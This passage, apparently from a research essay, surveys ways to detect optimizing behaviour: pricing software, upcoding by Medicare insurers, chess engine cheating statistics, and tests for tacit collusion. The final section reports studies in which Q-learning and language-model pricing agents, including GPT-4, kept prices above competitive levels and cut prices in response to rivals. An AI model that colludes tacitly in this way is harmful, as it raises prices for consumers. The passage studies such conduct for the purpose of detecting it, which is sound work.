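Margins in these duopolies did not clearly rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the algorithms were slowly learning to collude. A slow change suggests a learning algorithm more than a fixed rule, but station owners may also have been learning how to set up their software. This is less likely, though still possible, given one software company's statement that 80% to 90% of owners don't change the default operation.

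It is unclear which software the stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there. In a German trade magazine in 2017, a2i advertised a program that predicts results with a neural network and sets prices to meet the station's goals. An owner could choose a goal other than profit, such as keeping a certain market share. It is unclear from the company's published description whether the program plans ahead or experiments with prices.

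### Algorithmic sellers on Amazon

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, had a similar problem, because Amazon does not say which sellers use pricing software. They looked for sellers whose prices closely followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, they found algorithmic pricing on about a third of some 1,600 top products. They published their data and a list of the sellers they flagged, so others can check the classification, though not against a list of sellers known to use pricing software.

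The correlation test identifies sellers by a continuing relationship between prices, so it can flag a seller that has used software from the start. The petrol method needs prices from before and after the seller adopted the software. But a shared cost can also make two sellers' prices move together, and a program that sets prices mainly by demand may not follow any competitor closely. The correlation test is therefore best at finding simple rules such as "one cent below the lowest price", and may miss more capable optimizers.

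Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, applied the same idea to about two million Amazon products. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price correlation was above 0.3, and an average of 31.1% of sellers met this threshold. The test is stricter when the price record is longer. Two unrelated series without trends will have a correlation above 0.3 about 10% of the time with 20 observations, but only about 0.1% of the time with 100. Prices that drift over time will exceed the threshold by chance more often.

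Zhao and Berman then compared product categories by their level of algorithm use. Prices tended to be lower in categories where algorithm use was high and searching for products took a lot of effort. They suggest that algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising, which lowers the sellers' costs. This fits their simulations of learning algorithms, but the correlation measure doesn't show whether the Amazon sellers used programs that learn.

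Many pricing programs may not optimize. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on online sellers' commercial pricing tools. Participants used a dashboard to specify how their program should set its price, given the current prices and whether it had won the last round's "buy box" (the offer that a shopper gets by default). The program then followed those instructions in every period. A correlation test could correctly flag such a seller as algorithmic even though only the person who wrote the rule was optimizing.

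## Ranking health insurers by their response to payment rules

The US government pays health insurers by a published formula, so it knows exactly what an insurer gains from each diagnosis it reports, whereas researchers who study petrol stations can only estimate what a station gains from each price. But the government doesn't know how sick the patients are.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In 2025, 55% of those eligible got their cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a yearly sum for each member, and pays more for members with more recorded illness. In an example from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it had also reported vascular disease. Upcoding means reporting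 diagnoses that a patient's condition does not warrant.

Risk scores determine how much private insurers are paid for their members. MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress, projects that these scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Even after a standard deduction, this would cost the government an extra $22 billion. The industry disagrees. In a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance titled *MedPAC*, Buck (2026) cites a government analysis that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%.

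High scores do not prove upcoding, since an insurer may just keep fuller records. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* notes that they do not prove fraud either. An auditor who can investigate only a few insurers therefore needs a better way to choose them than by highest score.

### Why the records don't reveal an insurer's reluctance

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a method for ranking insurers by how willing they are to over-report. They assume that an insurer whose members have a true diagnosis rate d* chooses the reported rate d that maximizes

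R(d) − λ c(d − d*).

R is the payment, and c is the cost of exaggerating, which may include the risk of a penalty or the work of producing evidence for a diagnosis. Both are the same for every insurer, but insurers differ in λ, their reluctance to exaggerate. Each extra diagnosis adds no more to the payment than the one before, while exaggeration becomes more costly the further it goes.

In the paper's example, R(d) = d and c(x) = x², so doubling the exaggeration quadruples c. The best choice is then d = d* + 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a reluctance of λ = 10, and 5% of its members have the condition, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has a reluctance of λ = 30 and sicker members, 12% of whom have the condition, so it reports about 13.7%.

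The auditor sees only the reported rates. Insurer A's reported 10% fits a reluctance of 10 if the true rate is 5%, and a reluctance of 50 if the true rate is 9%. If none of its members have the condition, its reluctance is 5, and as the true rate approaches 10%, the reluctance that fits grows without limit. The auditor can therefore conclude only that A's reluctance is at least 5. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow down a quantity but cannot determine it.

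The lower limit is also a poor guide to which insurer exaggerates more. B's lower limit is 3.66, so an auditor who ranked insurers by it would investigate B first, although A exaggerates three times as much.

### Comparing insurers on the same patients

The auditor can put the two insurers in the right order by asking what each would report for the same patients. Suppose that only age affects the risk of the condition, which 4% of people under 75 and 14% of older people have. The following age groups would produce the rates in the example if each insurer exaggerates equally in both groups:

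| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Members under 75 | 90% | 20% |
| Reported rate, under 75 | 9% | 5.7% |
| Reported rate, 75 and over | 19% | 15.7% |
| Reported rate, all members | 10% | 13.7% |

A reports a higher rate than B in each age group, and its overall rate is lower only because its members are younger. With A's members, B would report 0.9 × 5.7% + 0.1 × 15.7% = 6.7%, compared with A's 10%. With B's members, A would report 17%, compared with B's 13.7%.

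Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer that would report more for the same patients always has the lower reluctance. The auditor doesn't need to know the true rates, or the exact form of R or c.

Real patients differ in many ways besides age, so the researchers treat the choice of insurer like a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the reported diagnosis. In the version they call S+IPW, they train a neural network to predict the diagnosis from a patient's traits and insurer. They give some patients more weight in training so that the insurers' memberships resemble one another. They then use the network to predict what each insurer in a pair would have reported for the same patients, and sort the insurers by these comparisons.

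Rough estimates are enough to rank the insurers. If each estimated difference between two insurers is within one percentage point of the truth, every pair that really differs by more than a point will be in the right order. The insurers can also fall slightly short of optimizing, because if each one misses its own best rate by less than half a point, this adds at most another point of error to a comparison.

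### Simulated insurers and real states

Nobody knows how reluctant real insurers are, so Chang and colleagues first tested the method on 20 simulated insurers with 500 patients each. They measured how many of the five least reluctant insurers an auditor would find by working down the ranking.

When the insurers' patients differed a lot, seven audits guided by S+IPW's ranking caught, on average, 86% of the five worst insurers. The best-known alternative, an anomaly detector that looks for records unlike their nearest neighbours, caught 52%. Seven audits in random order would catch 35%.

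The researchers also averaged the share caught over every possible number of audits. When patients differed most, S+IPW scored 0.837, random order 0.473, and ranking by reported diagnosis rate 0.299. Ranking by diagnosis rate did worse than random order because the simulation gave the most reluctant insurers the sickest patients. The researchers had chosen the values of λ so that this ranking would fail in this case and succeed when patients were similar.

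When the insurers' patients were alike, there was little to correct for, and the anomaly detector scored 0.648 to S+IPW's 0.614. Two other causal methods scored higher, at 0.755 and 0.728, but fell to 0.696 and 0.635 when patients differed most. An auditor would therefore need some idea of how much patients differ to choose the best method.

These results show that the method can estimate the ranking when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation, where every insurer maximized utility and the program had data on every trait that affected patients' health. The experiment is also hard to check from the paper, because with the printed formula and values of λ, every insurer would do best to report the condition for all its patients. That would leave no differences to rank, so the simulation must have used a different formula or different values.

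Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used traditional Medicare for a test on real data and ranked US states instead of insurers. They used the records of 37,893 people to predict who would have a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, based on age, sex, race and 2018 diagnoses. They then compared the ranking of states with 104 statistics about local health care, expecting more gaming where more providers were run for profit.

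Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers. The strongest was 0.294, with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers run for profit (p = 0.036). The next was 0.272, with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals (p = 0.053), and the other three had p-values above 0.1. This is very weak evidence, because among 104 statistics unrelated to the ranking, about two would show a positive correlation of at least 0.294 by chance.

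A state also isn't a decision-maker with its own reluctance to game the payment rules. Traditional Medicare is an unlikely place to find this kind of gaming because it mostly pays doctors for procedures, and MedPAC says they have little financial reason to record extra diagnoses there.

### What the ranking takes for granted

The method compares insurers fairly only if patients with the same measured traits are equally sick, whichever insurer they have. Suppose A's members are sicker than B's at every age, and A's true rates are 8% and 18% in the two age groups. A would then be exaggerating by only one point and would be more reluctant than B to exaggerate, but the table would be unchanged.

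Measuring more traits helps only if the insurer cannot manipulate them. The state ranking used past diagnoses to measure health, but an insurer that upcodes every year makes its members look sick in last year's records too, so this year's diagnoses seem justified.

MedPAC avoids past diagnoses and assumes that people are equally sick on average if they match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. Adding other traits made little difference to its overall estimate. Its figures for the ten largest insurers in 2024 range from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that UnitedHealth's average risk score in 2021 was 0.28 higher than it would have been with traditional Medicare's coding. The difference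 was 0.19 for all private insurers and only slightly more than zero for Kaiser Permanente. Differences in members' health may have affected these estimates, according to the paper.

A difference in reported rates need not come from gaming, even if the patients are equally sick. MedPAC cites a study of laboratory results and medical records that found obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private insurers' members than in traditional Medicare. Yet in another study it cites, private insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Recording practices probably explain most of that gap, but some of it may come from diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare never wrote down. Chang's method would rank an insurer with complete and honest records as less reluctant than one that misses half its members' illnesses.

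An insurer's low reluctance may also reflect its opportunity to exaggerate more than its motive. MedPAC notes that some insurers own medical practices, which makes it easier for them to influence what doctors record. Such an insurer might report more than an equally motivated rival.

The method cannot test whether insurers optimize, because it assigns a reluctance to any insurer that over-reports. For example, an insurer might report every condition mentioned anywhere in a patient's file, regardless of what the government paid. If this raised its reported rate from 5% to 10%, the model would assign it a reluctance of 10, the same as insurer A's. The revealed-preference tests of radars could find contradictions between choices made under different conditions. Here each insurer faces only one payment rule, so that comparison isn't possible. The ranking shows which insurers would respond most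 strongly to the payment rule if they were all optimizing.

### Changing the payment rule

A change in the payment rule tests whether an insurer is optimizing or following a fixed rule, since only an optimizer would respond to it. The causal definition of an agent relies on the same idea. In 2018, Medicare announced that it would again pay private insurers more for members with dementia, based on diagnoses from 2019 onwards. This change didn't apply to traditional Medicare, so its patients can be used to estimate what might have happened without the new payments.

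Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson (2023), in *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment*, counted first-time dementia diagnoses. Among private insurers' members, the yearly rate fell from 3.5% in 2016 to 3.4% in 2018, then rose to 3.7% in 2019. In traditional Medicare, it fell every year, from 4.3% in 2016 to 3.9% in 2019. A test for a break in the insurers' trend in 2019 gave an F-statistic of 393, but with millions of patients even a tiny break would be statistically significant, so the size of the change matters more.

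From 2016 to 2019, the dementia diagnosis rate rose by 0.2 points among Medicare Advantage insurers' members and fell by 0.4 points in traditional Medicare, a difference of 0.6 points. But some of that difference may have come from trends that began before the new rule. In *Changes to Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment and Dementia Diagnosis in Older Adults*, Haye, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) adjusted for time trends and patients' characteristics, using records of 85 million people living outside institutions. They estimated that the new payments raised the rate by 0.28 points, or 11.5%, relative to traditional Medicare. The result was similar when they left out 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and when they accounted for people who switched between the two systems.

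This comparison is much better evidence of a response to incentives than a ranking from a single year, because an insurer that had always recorded everything would have had no reason to find more dementia in 2019. It still assumes that nothing else that year affected dementia diagnoses only among private insurers' members. It also gives only an average, which would be the same if insurers covering 28% of members had each added one point and the others nothing.

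An insurer can respond to incentives without being dishonest. The increase in dementia diagnoses was concentrated among Black and Hispanic patients, people over 84 and people with low incomes, groups in which doctors had often missed dementia. In PRB's *Is Medicare Advantage Really an Advantage?*, Haye says that the new payments improved detection at least in part. But the researchers could not separate better detection from upcoding, and an insurer would profit from either.

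An observer can learn more when a rule changes many payments by different amounts, because a profit-seeking party should respond most where it gains most. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* studies a 1988 reform that changed what Medicare paid for 43% of hospital admissions. Hospitals moved patients into the diagnosis codes whose payments rose a lot, which earned them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year.

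Insurers' payments can change without a change in their behaviour. In 2024, Medicare began phasing in a new payment formula that leaves out some diagnoses private insurers report unusually often. *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson 2026) finds that insurers' 2024 risk scores were 18% above those of similar patients in traditional Medicare under the old formula, and 9% above under the new one. Both figures use the same diagnoses, recorded in 2023, so the drop comes from the formula. Researchers would have to compare what each insurer recorded before and after the change to see whether it responded. Insurers may have responded to an earlier formula that removed diagnoses in 2014 and 2015, when MedPAC saw the gap in risk scores grow faster.

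KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* describes a rule that may provide another test. Medicare will stop counting diagnoses that insurers find by searching old medical records, unless the diagnoses can be linked to a visit. An insurer that searched only for the money should search less, or arrange more visits where a doctor can record the same diagnoses.

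## Detecting chess engines from moves

Honest behaviour is much easier to predict in chess than in health insurance. We know that the players want to win, and a chess engine (a program that analyses positions) can estimate how much each move helps. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan says in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022) that ordinary software on a phone can now beat any human player.

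Chess also has a huge record of human play. In *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) collected 4.78 million games and used the engine Stockfish to score 270 million positions from them, a task that would have taken one computer about 50 years. Modern records usually include each player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on past results, so researchers can learn how people of each rating normally play.

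Even a player who works out every move alone is optimizing, so tests for cheating look specifically for moves better than that player could have found without help.

### Predicting an honest player's moves

In its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), the International Chess Federation (FIDE) approved only Regan's method for statistical judgements. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan (2024) treats the engine's score for a move as the move's utility to the player. His model gives each possible move a probability that depends on the player's rating and how much worse the move is than the best one. As in the maximum entropy model of goal-directedness, better moves are more likely, especially for more competent players.

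For example, the model might give a player a 60% chance of finding the best move in a position, a 30% chance of choosing one that is 0.2 pawns worse, and a 10% chance of choosing one that is a full pawn worse. The player would then match the engine 0.6 times on average and lose 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.16 pawns. Regan's talk adds these up over all positions t:

expected matches = Σ_t p_(1,t), and expected loss = Σ_t Σ_i p_(i,t) δ_(i,t).

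Here p_(i,t) is the probability of the i-th best move and δ_(i,t) is the value it loses, on a scale that Regan adjusts. He fits the model so that both totals agree with real games. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* recommends then checking the model on tens of thousands of sets of games by presumably honest players.

The z-score is the difference between the actual and expected totals, divided by the model's predicted standard deviation. FIDE's version combines three such scores. One counts matches with the engine's first choice, one also counts moves that tie for best, and one uses the average loss of value.

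In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) reports that a player rated 1400 typically matches Stockfish on about 39% of moves, one rated 2100 on 50%, and one rated 2800, about the level of the world's best, on 61%. The range is narrow partly because some positions have an obvious best move that nearly everyone finds.

Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 250 moves over a nine-game tournament, not counting the openings. In 50 of the positions the engine's best move is obvious, and in each of the other 200 the player has a 37.5% chance of finding it. The expected number of matches with the engine is 50 + 75 = 125, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.375 × 0.625) = 6.85. If the player matches the engine 153 times, the z-score is (153 − 125)/6.85 = 4.09. An honest player would score this high in about one tournament in 46,000.

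Regan also converts the quality of a player's moves into an Intrinsic Performance Rating, the rating at which his model predicts moves of that quality. Judging by matches alone, this player performed like someone rated 2800.

The z-score is reliable only if the predicted number of matches is accurate. If 90 of the 250 positions had an obvious best move, the expected number of matches would be 150 and the z-score only 0.5. Regan therefore starts with a quick screening test that compares players with broad averages, then uses a full test, which takes hours of computing per game, to examine the positions they actually faced. He says the full test most often finds that a suspicious player simply had easier choices than usual.

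The rating may also be out of date. If the player has improved to 2300 since it was calculated, the expected number of matches rises by about eight. The chance that an honest player would score 4.09 or more then rises from one in 46,000 to about one in 600.

### Screening thousands of players

A high score is less remarkable when officials screen many players. Among 5,000 honest players, there is a 10% chance that at least one will reach a z-score of 4.09 by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, officials would have to set the threshold at about 4.26, which each honest player has a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching, and the player in the example would fall just short of it.

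Regan estimates that FIDE's prize events produce close to 100,000 player results a year. At that volume, about two honest players a year would reach a z-score of 4.09. Keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% would require a threshold of 4.89.

The share of flagged players who are guilty depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in games played in person, or perhaps one in 5,000, and about one in 50 online. At the lower in-person rate, 100,000 results would include ten from cheaters. Even if all ten reached 4.09, about one in six of the flagged players would be honest. If only one did, two-thirds of the flagged players would be honest. Online, the same number of results would include 2,000 from cheaters, so nearly all the flagged players would be guilty unless very few cheaters scored that high.

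When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if their z-score is above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online. An honest player would exceed 5.00 about once in 3.5 million tries. The player then has to rebut the presumption.

These probabilities assume that honest scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes. In 2023, Regan's screening test gave the equivalent of a z-score of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only four points in nine games. If the bell curve held, an honest player would get such a result about once in 35 years of FIDE events. Unless the player cheated and still did badly, extreme screening scores are probably more common among honest players than the curve implies. Regan allows only the full test to support a judgement.

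### A test to repeat after every game

An arbiter may want to check a player after each game and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but repeating an ordinary test this way makes an honest player more likely to fail. If the arbiter ran a test at the 5% level on the growing record after each of 20 games, an honest player would have about a 25% chance of failing at least once.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test that avoids this problem. It also uses information that match counts leave out, namely when the good moves occur. Unaided players tend to do worse in difficult positions, so a player who does unusually well around them may be getting help. The main measure for a game is

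A = ½ Σ_t q_t (c_(t−1) − c_(t+1)),

where q_t is the quality of move t and c_t is the difficulty of the position. It is high when good moves come just after the difficulty has peaked. Rearranging the same moves within a game can change A but not the number of matches.

The running test works as follows:

1. The arbiter calculates A and five similar measures for a set of honest games, and uses them to score how unusual any game is.
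2. For each new game, p is the share of honest games that are at least as unusual.
3. The arbiter converts p into a factor, f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p)/(p (ln p)²). A typical game with p = 0.5 gives 0.64, and an unusual one with p = 0.01 gives 4.45.
4. The arbiter multiplies the factors together and flags the player if the product ever reaches 100.

Statisticians call this running product an e-process. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the player is cheating. If the player is honest, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler ends up with at most €1 on average, whenever they stop. The chance of ever reaching €100 is therefore at most 1%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at €100 would have more than €1 on average. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however many games the arbiter checks.

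Turk and Polson tested the method on simulated players. One who got a lot of help produced these results:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.026 | 0.225 | 0.122 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.147 | 0.720 | 0.393 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Factor | 2.53 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 17.75 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 17.75 |
| Product | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 45.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 172.6 |

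Games 4 and 10 supply almost all the evidence, and most of the other games slightly reduce the total. With 800 honest games for comparison, p cannot fall much below 1/800, so no game can count for more than 17.75.

For players with this much help, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.313 a game, so it should reach the threshold of ln 100 after about 15 games. The median in the simulations was 14. None of 400 honest players reached the threshold in 60 games.

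The 1% limit applies to each player, so among 5,000 honest players, up to 50 could be flagged on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the arbiter would need a threshold of 100,000, which a heavily assisted player would take about 37 games to reach. The guarantee also requires honest games that represent the player's current strength and style. Turk and Polson assume that an honest player's games are independent, but fatigue during a match could make them dependent.

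### How much help the tests can detect

In another simulation, Turk and Polson varied how many of the player's moves in each game came from an engine. The player made 40 moves per game, and each match had 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Probability of a flag during the match |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

The test therefore detects cheating only when a player gets help on roughly a fifth to a third of moves. These figures depend on how the simulated cheats behaved. They played their good moves one move after a difficult position, whereas a real cheat would presumably want help in the difficult position itself. The main measure would then stay near zero, though the other five might detect the cheating.

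The test also ignores how good the moves are overall, so counting matches may work better against a cheat who doesn't deliberately play worse elsewhere. In the earlier example, five assisted moves in each of the nine games would add about 28 matches, enough to produce the z-score of 4.09. Turk and Polson found that the two approaches complement each other. They measured how often each test ranked a random assisted game as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing would score 50%. When the player had a little help on every move, a test based on totals scored 100% and the test based on order scored 59%. When Turk and Polson rearranged the moves of honest games so that the totals stayed the same, the totals test scored 49% and the order test 95%. A test that used both scored 99% in the first case and 94% in the second.

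Even counting matches is unlikely to catch a player who gets engine help on one move per game. In the example, this help would add fewer than six matches over the tournament and raise the z-score by 0.8. The average z-score would not reach 5 until about 330 games. Even then, officials would have to rule out that the player was honest but underrated by about 140 points, since such a player would match the engine just as often.

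One or two engine moves can decide a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, Keren (2026) had two weak engines play each other and let a much stronger one choose a few of White's moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½, White averaged 0.51 without help, 0.71 with one well-timed move and 0.82 with two. By the standard rating formula, these gains correspond to about 140 and 255 rating points. Keren has not yet tested whether humans would gain as much.

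An observer can thus detect heavy use of a strong optimizer from the quality of moves alone, but not occasional use. Detecting even heavy use requires a known objective and a good model of unaided play, which few other repeated games offer. In those other games, a counterpart that usually follows a simple rule and calculates only at a few decisive moments would be at least as hard to detect as a chess player who occasionally uses an engine.

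### Combining moves with other evidence

FIDE lets officials use a z-score of 2.50 or more to support other evidence of cheating. About one honest player in 160 would score that high, so the score alone is weak evidence. But if a witness's report had already made cheating as likely as not, and half of cheats would score at least 2.50, such a score would raise the odds of cheating to about 80 to 1.

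FIDE also treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. It applied its rules on accusations to the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had publicly questioned other players' results. According to FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), he relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings. Experts consulted by FIDE's Fair Play Commission said that streaks need great care and that accuracy and performance ratings are unreliable as proof of misconduct. A player who wins 97% of games has a 25% chance of winning the next 46 in a row, and will almost certainly have such a run somewhere in a thousand games. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026) reports that Kramnik received a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and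 could appeal the decision.

Statistics can also fail to confirm cheating when other evidence is strong. In October 2024, arbiters at the Spanish Team Championship found a phone hidden in a toilet. Grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko admitted using it during a game, but denied consulting an engine. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, the first ruling in the case, says that his z-score was above 2.50 with one reference engine but not with newer ones. The judges could not conclude from this that he had received useful help, but said the results did not exonerate him either.

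FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) describes the appeal. The Fair Play Commission noted that three of eight tests exceeded 2.50 for the game in question, but accepted that it would be unfair to single out that game and ignore the other five tests. Shevchenko still lost his grandmaster title and received a three-year ban, according to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025).

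Sometimes officials don't need the statistics. FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at ‘Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025’* (2026) concerns a young player who had a phone in his shoe, with the position from his game open on a chess site. The judges had a report from Regan but decided it was not relevant, and banned the player for two years.

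## Forcing a price cut to see how AI pricing agents respond

When two pricing programs keep their prices high without communicating, a competition authority may have no direct evidence of collusion to find. Economists call this behaviour tacit collusion if each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to punish a cut. High prices alone do not prove it, since both sellers may follow a fixed markup that happens to be high, or may have misjudged what customers will pay. Proving it requires knowing how a seller would respond to a price cut that hasn't happened, which is called its off-path behaviour.

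Most of the studies below use the same game. Two sellers set prices for similar products that cost them $1 a unit. Each of 100 customers buys from one seller or from neither, and seller 1's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. This formula gives the following profits per round:

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
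|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Highest joint profit | $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.17 | $19.99 |

By undercutting, seller 1 earns an extra $7.42. If seller 2 never responds, seller 1 can undercut in every round, so the high prices last only until somebody tries it. But if seller 2 responds by charging $1.47 for one round, and seller 1 charges the same, seller 1 earns $11.45 less in that round than it would have at the high price, which is more than it gained from the cut.

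Researchers often report an index that is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly outcome, where joint profit is highest. The index can be calculated from prices or profits, but neither version shows whether any agent would punish a price cut.

### Q-learning sellers

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had two Q-learning programs play this game, then forced one of them to cut its price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment with the same settings. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate Q of the long-run profit. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

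Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the situation, a is the price, r is the profit and s′ is the situation in the next round. The learning rate α (0.15) controls how far one round moves the estimate. The discount factor δ (0.95) is how much a dollar in the next round is worth now. The programs chose almost every price at random at first, but after a million rounds they chose at random only about 2% of the time.

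The programs learned to keep prices high. When Calvano's team forced one to undercut, the other cut its price too, and the punishment faded over several rounds. In Tran and Yu's version, the price index averaged 0.73. The forced cut lost money, and the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large.

Researchers dispute whether this response is punishment. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin showed in 2024 that Q-learning sellers also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu found the same, and their programs cut prices by 1.26 per unit of the rise. A price rise takes no customers from the rival, so there is nothing to punish. But grim trigger, the textbook strategy for sustaining collusion, also responds to any departure from the agreed price. The more cautious reading is that the programs had learned one safe pair of prices and cut prices in response to any other pair. This response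 still makes undercutting unprofitable.

Researchers also disagree about whether competing firms would ever choose such programs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game between the programs' designers. Each designer picks one of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and the researchers simulated all million pairs in a simpler market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When each designer's settings were the best response to the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive outcomes occurred only with pairs in which at least one designer would want to switch to different settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers would have to collude in choosing the settings.

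Their result depends partly on how they score the programs. They count profits earned during learning, when experimenting lowers profits, whereas Calvano's team looked only at behaviour after learning. The second approach suits a firm that trains its program in a simulation before using it. But the program would then face a rival it had not trained with, and Carissimo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down in that situation. Training also takes a long time. At one price an hour, the 2.5 million rounds in Tran and Yu's experiment would take about 285 years.

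Learning algorithms do not typically settle on high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other standard algorithms against one another and themselves in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices.

The forced cut also does not show that a Q-learning seller is optimizing at the time of the test. Tran and Yu had switched off learning by then, so each program followed a fixed table of prices, and any optimizing had taken place during training.

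### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need millions of practice rounds, because they are already trained on a broad range of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set the prices for both sellers. In each of 300 rounds, the model read its instructions, the last 100 rounds of market data and its own notes from the round before. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not describe how customers respond to prices, mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer.

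The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Prices rose above the Nash equilibrium with both sets, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to the joint maximum. The main results also held for the newer model GPT-5.2.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Average prices were above the Nash level in 76% of runs with the first instructions and 29% with the second. Garra then reduced the sellers' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging. Prices under the first instructions fell close to the Nash level, as they should if the sellers respond to incentives.

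Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in two ways. First, they fitted this equation to the prices:

price = a + b × (own last price) + c × (rival's last price) + error.

A positive c means that a seller tends to charge less after its rival charges less. For GPT-4, c was 0.10 with the first instructions and 0.02 with the second. But a seller that only maximizes the current round's profit also charges less when it expects a low price from its rival. Tran and Yu told another model, gpt-oss-20b, to ignore future profits, which removes any reason to punish, and c was 0.21.

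Second, Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an earlier round and replaced the seller's notes with notes from other games that warned against a price war. The seller then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that worry about a price war raises a seller's own price, but it doesn't show that the rival would have started one.

### Comparing a market with its copy

To find out what the rival would do, Tran and Yu use a paired deviation test:

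1. They let two agents play for a while, then copy the market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, they force one agent to lower its price for one round, either by 10% or to its best response.
3. Both versions continue with the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the forced cut.
4. They divide the difference in the rival's next price by the size of the cut.

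For example, suppose both agents charge $1.81, and the researchers force one of them to charge $1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, its response is 1 per unit, meaning it fully matched the cut.

Keeping the random draws the same matters because language models choose their words partly by chance. Without a forced cut, the two versions gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of cases on the researchers' own machines, but in only 23% to 45% of cases for models reached through OpenAI's service, which does not fully control the randomness. The remaining randomness makes the estimates for those models noisier but does not bias them.

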